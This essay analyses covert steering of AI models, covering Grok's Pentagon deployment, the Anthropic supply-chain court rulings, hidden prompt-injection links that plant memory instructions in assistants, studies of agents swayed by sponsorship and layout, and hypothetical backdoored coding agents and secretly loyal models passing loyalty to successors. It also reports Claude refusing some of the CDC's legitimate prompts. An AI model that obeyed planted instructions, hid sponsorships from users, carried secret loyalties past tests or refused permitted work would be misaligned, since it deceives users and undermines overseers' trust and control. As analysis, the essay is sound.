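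Grok then moved closer to military decisions. In February 2026, xAI reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use it on classified systems for all lawful purposes, a condition that Anthropic had refused. By June the military was using it in Project Maven, its targeting programme, according to a sworn statement from the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. The statement mentions strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the war with Iran. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, attributes this to Grok, while AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) attributes it to the Maven system as a whole. The government filed the statement to defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, so Stanley had good reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. He also listed more routine work, such as writing reports, forecasting supplies and managing personnel.

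On August 31, the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, with approval to handle sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A month later, Musk reposted a claim that Grok was helping to power America.gov, a new federal AI website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) repeats the claim but cites only his post.

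Grok's most influential user may have been President Trump. In December 2025, before most of these events, he spent hours in the Oval Office with Musk, asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to an official cited in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). Procurement rules don't apply when a president asks a chatbot for its opinion.

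### Objections and the government's replies

In February 2026, more than 30 groups asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use, in the third such letter organised by the advocacy group Public Citizen (described in Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*). GSA staff warned their superiors that Grok tended towards "unsafe compliance", and people who had reviewed it for the government told The Wall Street Journal that planted data could corrupt it more easily than other models. A GSA official replied that the agency had followed established procedures, and a Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. The GSA's site for trying out AI models displayed xAI's logo but did not offer Grok.

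In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent the Pentagon ten questions about leaks, cyberattacks, testing and mistakes in targeting. She asked for the Pentagon's communications with Musk about the agreement, but did not ask whether he or his staff could change the model after the Pentagon approved it.

House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) came closer to that question in an October letter to Trump. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, who signed it, argued that chatbots can serve the "commercial, political, or personal agendas of their designers". They were alarmed by reports that a few weeks before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Grok had told Trump that many Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's fall. They also noted that Musk has large business interests in China, which backed Maduro. But the reported answer would hardly have pleased Beijing, and it was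 a common opinion of Maduro, so it is not evidence that Musk had influenced what Grok said. Raskin and Garcia asked Trump to preserve the conversations and have someone brief them by November 11. The records would let investigators compare Grok's answers with other models'.

The Pentagon is responding to worries about any one AI supplier by using several. An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having several suppliers does little to help an officer who receives a finished summary and can't tell which model wrote it.

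In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission suggested that companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". Its proposal would cover covert steering by an owner. According to The New Republic, the proposal mentions xAI only in a footnote that quotes the company's advertising.

### How an owner differs from a spy

An owner already has lawful access to every stage of training and can replace employees who object, whereas a foreign intelligence service has to break into the AI company or recruit someone inside it, and then avoid discovery. In the payoff model, the owner's fixed cost of steering the AI is therefore almost zero, so even a small gain could justify it.

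An owner can also explain a change to a model easily, because developers adjust their models all the time and many people sincerely believe that chatbots need correcting. An investigator who found that a foreign agent had made a change would have little left to prove, but one who traced a change to the owner would still have to show the owner's intent. The owner could call it a correction or blame an employee.

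On the other hand, owners have more to lose than spies whom prosecutors can't reach. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and proof that it had secretly steered a military customer's model would threaten its contracts and its share price. An owner who gives staff such orders also creates witnesses, though fewer if AI systems do more of the work of building models. Buyers have so far forgiven Grok's public failures quickly. Those failures were embarrassing, but they weren't plots against a customer, so they are weak evidence of the penalty for a plot. Still, another owner might conclude from them that the government would tolerate a lot.

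### Why the known cases were so crude

Users noticed the May change within hours and Grok's searches for Musk's views within two days. Neither looks like a skilled conspiracy, but that doesn't show that owners have little interest in covert steering.

That is roughly right for the changes Musk announced himself. He wanted Grok to argue with what he considers left-wing orthodoxy on X, and he wanted people to know it. If he had been trying to sway companies or agencies, the obvious place for a slant would have been the version sold to businesses, and the Times found little there. Carelessness better explains the unapproved changes, since a little thought would have kept Grok from bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball.

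But the cases that became public can't show how common quiet steering is. They all happened on a chatbot with a vast audience, many of whom enjoy finding its faults and posting screenshots. A classified network has fewer users, and they can't publish what they see, so the same change could be far less likely to be exposed there. This is a reason to check the models on such networks, but it isn't evidence that any have been steered, since the same argument would apply to a supplier that had never altered its model.

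The Pentagon is well placed to check whether Grok reflects its owner's views. It could regularly put the same questions to its own version of Grok, the public version and a rival model, and ask xAI to explain the differences. It would also need a record of every change xAI made to the government version, including who approved it.

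## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a military buyer that distrusts its supplier

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk, partly on the grounds that it might tamper with a military model. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and officials argued that a company with such firm views might act on them through the model. Two federal courts reviewed the government's actions under different laws and reached opposite results.

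### How the military came to rely on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top-secret projects.

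Public records contain little about particular missions. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that heard the second case, mentioned in an April order that the department had used Claude in connection with military operations. Press reports tied Claude to the January 3 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Palantir's Maven targeting system also ran Claude early in the war with Iran. That war began on February 28, the day after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

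The government's threats also show how much it relied on Claude. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He threatened to declare the company a security risk if it kept its limits, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk, he still required it to keep serving the department for up to six months.

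### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for defence customers were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

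Amodei explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Amodei didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted either use, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed more about who would decide how Claude was used than about the uses themselves. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

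Anthropic's limits were contract terms. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude, so "veto" is a strong word for what it had. The limits were an open form of influence, because the department could read them, argue about them and buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

Hegseth's complaint better fits an exchange that Michael described. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who has to phone a company during an operation has a problem, even if the company always agrees. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

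Anthropic refused the department's final terms on February 26. The next day, after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and forbade every military contractor from doing any business with it. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws.

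### What the government said it feared

The government's case rests on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" or try to disable it during military operations if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. He also called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

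Michael gave several reasons why the danger had grown. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, and used the press to pressure the department. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the Maduro raid. None of these is an act of tampering. Before the department took action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

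Two Anthropic executives answered the technical claims in declarations to the court. They said that a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and that Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off the copies on the department's systems. Anthropic also can't patch a model as it would ordinary software. To change how Claude behaves there, it must train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before the department approves it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

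Anthropic had an interest in describing its product this way, but the government offered no evidence against that description. The government also changed its account. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the danger from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

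Their remaining fear was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model before delivering it, so that the model reflected the company's "moral and policy judgments". That would fully qualify as covert steering. It is also much more plausible than a remote switch, because a supplier controls the training of every new model.

Lin pointed out that the department's demands did little to address this fear. A company willing to tamper secretly could sign any contract and tamper anyway, so accepting "all lawful uses" would not have made Anthropic a safer supplier.

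The government had one real example of Claude interfering with an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. A supplier's rules for the general public can evidently obstruct a specialist customer. Users can see a refusal, though, and the government's lawyers were worried about changes that nobody would notice.

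### Two laws and two rulings

In US procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone will sabotage, subvert or manipulate a product the government depends on. The two laws that Hegseth used define it differently, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
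| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage and similar acts, or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that the older law targets "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", so a contract dispute, however stubborn, did not make Anthropic an adversary. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who oversaw research and engineering, wrote this one while negotiating with the company. The record described no milder measures that officials had considered.

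Lin also found unlawful retaliation. The record showed no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the argument became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrust. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here", which he is unlikely to have written if he truly expected sabotage.

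The D.C. Circuit read the newer law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

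The majority also addressed the point about static models, saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair reply, because AI models go out of date quickly and freezing one protects the customer from the developer's influence only until the customer needs a better model. Lin responded that the department decides when to install each new version and can test it first.

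The majority's reading of "manipulate" seems to cover ordinary training, which is how every developer gives a model its character. It also groups a supplier that openly declines to provide a function with one that secretly disables it. The difference matters a great deal before a battle, because the military can plan around a refusal it knows about, though a commander who needs the function during the battle may not care.

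Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson thought that it too must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. In Henderson's view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is evidently a mistake, since Henderson was dissenting from that position.

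The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks, the ban on contractors and a formal designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. They do disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term.

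Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that it had other threats in mind. The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

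On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions. The government appealed that order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In August the appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, pending a ruling from the D.C. Circuit. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

### Could a supplier do it, and would this one?

Much of the argument in court mixed up two questions: whether an AI company could covertly steer a model it sells to the military, and whether there was reason to think Anthropic would.

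The answer to the first question is probably yes, for a new model. Lin noted that the department tests each version on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. But the lack of evidence in the government's filings doesn't show that the tests would catch one. Kwon and colleagues reported that tests of a model's answers can miss even a simple secret loyalty, so the government could have made a stronger technical argument than it did.

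But that argument would apply to every AI company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that many of the department's software suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. The department was also bringing Grok onto classified systems, even though xAI had twice blamed unapproved changes for answers Grok had given.

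In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it couldn't be trusted. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an increasingly hostile posture, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Trust matters more when a buyer can't inspect what it is buying, as most of Crypto AG's customers couldn't.

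But if Anthropic set new red lines, it would be making new demands openly. That would be a good reason for the department to look for another supplier, but poor evidence that Anthropic would cheat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes the better case for the department. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. This argument supports ending the contract, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product.

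There was almost no evidence that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but did not claim to have found any. It had praised the company for two years while the same two limits were in force. Lin concluded that officials had no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion without finding that Anthropic had planned sabotage.

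The payoff model also suggests that Anthropic is unlikely to tamper with Claude. The company objected publicly to autonomous weapons, so it would be the obvious suspect if Claude failed in such a weapon. The probability that investigators would trace tampering to the company, *a*, would therefore be close to 1. Its loss, *L*, could include its other government work and the confidence of its business customers. A supplier that meant to sabotage the military would do better to accept every term and keep quiet.

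Penalties may, however, be less likely to deter Anthropic than a company that cares only about profit. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it still refused to give up its limits. The department could reasonably have taken this into account. But Anthropic stated its position openly, and willingness to lose revenue over an open refusal is weak evidence of willingness to deceive.

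At the hearing, Katsas raised a concern that applies even if nobody tampers with the model. He said that even without a remote switch, "the model is unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both are right about the technology, but its unpredictability supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons as much as it supports the government's exclusion of Anthropic. If the department can't be sure what a model will do, it should be especially wary of letting the model choose targets without a person involved.

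### The buyer's own leverage

A large customer, as well as the supplier, can shape a military model by demanding changes as a condition of buying. The US government has done so through published rules.

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December on writing these principles into contracts. A supplier that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

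Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule of January 2026 concerned what the military may do with a model rather than what the model says. Both rules are open influence, since suppliers and voters can read them. Anthropic could also challenge the consequences in court, where the government had to file its reasoning on a public docket. If officials had quietly asked an engineer to remove Claude's objections to some task, they would have left no such record.

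The 2025 order permits a slant that users can easily see, so it draws a line close to the one between open influence and covert steering. "Neutral" is much harder to define. Officials decide whether a model passes, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what they would like. The order sets terms only for federal purchases, but as with China's content rules, its effects may reach users who have never heard of it.

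The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds to the government's leverage. Losing a contract is an ordinary business risk, but a security label also affects a company's dealings with other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions in early 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

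This pressure could also make covert steering harder to prevent. A supplier that sees a competitor punished for stating its limits may decide not to state its own. It might then drop those limits, as the department wants, or keep training them into the model without disclosing them. In the second case, the government would get the undisclosed guardrails its lawyers said they feared.

The government's leverage depends on having another supplier. In February, Hegseth said the decision to cut off Anthropic was final. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. Ten days later, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos.

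## Companies that try to sway AI assistants' recommendations

Ordinary businesses also have a reason to steer AI assistants, because a recommendation can bring in a sale. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that hid instructions in web links so that people's assistants would remember those companies and favour them.

### Hidden instructions

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, such as their preferred writing style. The companies offered people a button that would summarise a web page with AI. People who clicked it had asked only for a summary, but the button also covertly instructed their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

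Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different attempts to sway AI assistants among links in email traffic, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools produce the links, so a company needs almost no technical skill. These companies got their own readers to deliver the message to the assistant, whereas the Pravda network depends on chatbots finding its articles.

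Microsoft did not report how often assistants followed the instructions, how long the effect lasted, or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including one about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a manipulated recommendation. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the reported problems. Thirty-one companies are too few to support its suggestion that the practice is already widespread, though a search of email would miss many buttons on websites.

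### How much people shop with AI

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. About 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. They may only have asked a chatbot for advice, so the figure doesn't show how many let an AI agent buy for them. Industry forecasts put US retail sales through such agents at up to $1 trillion by 2030, but many firms that make such forecasts also sell advice on the subject.

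### What moves an agent's choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what influences AI agents' purchases. Each page showed eight real products of one kind, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked agents running on three models to buy something suitable for a typical person.

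A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column, but Claude did not. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect.

Labels and ratings also had large effects. The table shows how often each agent would buy a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

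| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

In a separate test, another AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. The average probably understates what a seller could gain by testing many descriptions on an agent and keeping the one that worked best.

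The agents had unusual freedom because the imaginary customer had no particular requirements. When the researchers specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models almost always followed the instruction. Developers have also since replaced these models, and an update can change an agent's preferences. Gemini, for example, switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top between one version and the next. But newer agents still seem to be open to influence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models and found them highly susceptible to design tricks that work on people. Letting the models reason first changed which tricks worked best but did not remove the effect.

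The small penalty for a "Sponsored" label gives sellers a reason to prefer unlabeled influence. An advertiser still gains if it buys a better position, but it would gain more if the agent couldn't tell it had paid.

### From suggesting to buying

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers to test how often people reject a suggestion. Participants chose a book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

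| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% |

Persuasion strongly influenced these shoppers, but position alone made little difference. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect. Participants were also bad at identifying which books the chatbot had promoted, scoring 17.9% on average when it argued openly and 9.5% when it hid its intent.

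Hiding the intent therefore cut detection by about half, but it also halved the amount by which sponsored choices exceeded the 20% expected by chance. In the payoff model, these two changes would roughly cancel out. The comparison is loose, because a shopper's suspicion is very different from public exposure.

It is also unclear how much the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot persuaded were about as likely to keep it as the others. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly points out that studies of agents measure what a model picks rather than whether the customer is better off.

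When an assistant does the buying, a seller no longer has to persuade the customer. Even the most persuasive chatbot in the experiment failed to sway nearly 40% of participants, but an agent buys the product it chooses. The customer may also never see the alternatives, and someone who receives slightly overpriced toothpaste has little reason to ask why the agent chose it. Each steered decision is therefore worth more to the seller and less likely to be discovered, which together raise the payoff model's ceiling.

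Shops gain influence as well. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. A shop could sell that position to the highest bidder, and the customer would never see the page. But an agent can keep a record of what it considered, and a company that buys thousands of items could audit those records much more easily than its staff's shopping habits.

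### Advertising by the assistant's own maker

The maker of an assistant writes its instructions, so it doesn't need to hide them in links. In January, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month versions, two days after Google said it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT's adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries.

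OpenAI promises "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It labels the adverts, places them apart from the answer, and says a separate system selects them. Microsoft also puts adverts below Copilot's answers. Anthropic says it will keep Claude free of adverts and won't let advertisers influence its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

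A labelled advert beside an independent answer influences users openly. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which talk to users who click on an advert. Their influence is also open, but they resemble the labelled chatbot in the book experiment, which got more than half of participants to choose a sponsored book despite its label.

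Little outside evidence shows whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Search Engine Land reported a study in which only 3.63% of ChatGPT's advertisers also appeared as sources in its answers. That fits the promise, but it doesn't show whether those companies appeared more often after they began to pay. An academic audit using 91 simulated accounts found that lower-income users were more likely to see adverts, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, but the audit didn't examine whether the adverts changed the answers. OpenAI says that adverts haven't affected its measures of consumer trust, but the book experiment suggests that people wouldn't notice most steering.

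A better test would track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after the company starts advertising, and compare it with similar companies that never advertise. Advertisers can't easily do this for their own adverts because they don't see which conversations trigger the adverts, and OpenAI has no plans to report this to them, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

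OpenAI would struggle to sell places in its answers secretly, because it would have to tell the buyers what they were paying for. Fewer people would need to know if it favoured its own products.

### What happens without a promise

Any travel site or shop that builds an assistant on someone else's model can ask the assistant to favour sponsors. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require each model to favour certain airlines. Customers then asked for a recommendation, with the sponsored flight costing nearly twice as much as the alternative.

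Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to poorer ones (49%).

In another test, customers asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight instead. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned it. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so checking the facts would not have alerted a customer to a problem.

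This evidence shows that an operator who wanted biased recommendations could often get them with a few lines of text. Steering the model then takes almost no money or effort, as was the case for Grok's owner. The evidence does not show that ChatGPT or any other live product treats customers this way.

Customers can protect themselves to some extent, but only if they know to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments and found that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations to about 2% of their usual rate in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

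### Does money motivate tampering?

The 31 companies that Microsoft found changed only what an assistant remembered, not the model itself. These cases therefore don't contradict Banerjee and Aarne's view that ransomware pays criminals better than tampering with AI models.

Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about most outsiders when it comes to changes to the model itself. Profiting from biased investment advice, their example, would take a lot of capital. An attacker would need to hold $100 million of the favoured shares to make $1 million from a 1% price rise, and would have to sell them before the price fell back.

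Influencing what an assistant reads avoids some of these problems. One of the instructions Microsoft found was for assistants to treat a blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance. A website that earns money from its readers can profit from some extra visitors without having to move a market or time a trade.

The difference in cost matters more than the difference in method. If each extra sale is worth $100, a company that spends $5,000 on planted text needs 50 sales to recover its money. A company that spends $2 million to have a model altered needs 20,000, even if nobody finds out. Banerjee and Aarne's argument depends on high costs and low returns, so it doesn't apply to influence that costs almost nothing.

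A company may add a hidden instruction simply because it is free, so the number of companies that have tried this doesn't show that it works well. Competitors can do the same, which leaves every assistant with several "best" suppliers in its memory, and the assistant's maker can block these instructions for everyone at once. A change to the model would be harder for competitors to copy and might last until the next version.

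Altering a model could therefore become more tempting if agents come to handle a large share of spending. If the $1 trillion forecast proved correct, diverting 0.1% of those sales would bring the sellers who received them $1 billion in revenue. But a seller profits only when the agent chooses its products, so unlike a ransomware gang, it would be an obvious suspect if anyone discovered the tampering.

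## AI that writes software and trains its successors

A flaw in a popular program can affect everyone who runs it, whereas an AI assistant's recommendation usually affects one purchase. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took advantage of this in 2020 through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The SVR broke into SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which customers installed because they trusted the company.

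In February 2021 the White House said that about 18,000 organisations had downloaded a tampered SolarWinds update, and that the intruders had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later estimated that the SVR had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through the update.

Spies have to explore each network they enter, so each intrusion adds to the risk that someone will notice. In December 2020 the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network and traced it to Orion, about nine months after the first tampered updates went out. This exposed the whole operation. The SVR had been selective, which is the best strategy under the payoff model, but targeting a security company was risky.

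### A hypothetical attack in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case that resembles the SolarWinds hack on a much larger scale. A compromised coding agent writes exploitable flaws only into American software, where they look like ordinary programming mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install this software. Chinese intelligence then launches a coordinated attack and gains control of payment systems, military systems and industrial machinery.

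SolarWinds' customers could remove the tampered update. In the story, withdrawing the coding agent leaves the flaws in programs that customers have already written with it, and nobody can tell which code is safe. American companies and agencies have to rewrite years of work, while Chinese technology companies gain market share. A state that wants to weaken a rival would therefore keep gaining after discovery, unlike the manufacturer in the payoff model.

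The story assumes that AI writes 95% of new code at top American technology companies by 2028. To support this, Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. Cherny is not a typical user because he created the tool, but the figures companies report are moving toward 95%. Large technology companies were reporting 25 to 30% when Banerjee and Aarne wrote, and Alphabet has since reported 50% for Google.

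The attack itself is less convincing. The story mentions "a handful of coding agents" but has a single tampered model expose the whole economy, which would require that model to dominate the market. It also assumes that for nine months no customer checks the code with another company's model and finds a pattern. Attacking a country's banks and armed forces at the same time would be close to an act of war, so China would have little reason to do it outside a major crisis. In ordinary years its spies would probably exploit a small fraction of the systems they could reach, as the SVR did, though they might manage a larger fraction if AI agents explored those systems for them.

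### When the product is another model

A coding agent's influence lasts as long as people use the agent or the programs it wrote. AI research is different because it produces another AI model. A model that helps build its successor may write training software, prepare examples and grade answers. If someone has steered that model, it might steer its successor too, and the successor might do the same to the next model.

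*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if one generation of AI systems inside a company were secretly loyal to one person, it could make later generations loyal to that person too, including some that ended up in government and the armed forces. Even thorough testing by a military buyer might then come too late, because the company's internal models would have become loyal years before the purchase and could have put a lot of effort into getting the product through its tests.

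Influence over a model could be worth more if its successors inherit it. Suppose that a steered model passes the influence to its successor with probability p unless someone discovers the scheme first, which happens with probability q at each model. The average number of models affected, counting the first, is then 1/(1 − p(1 − q)).

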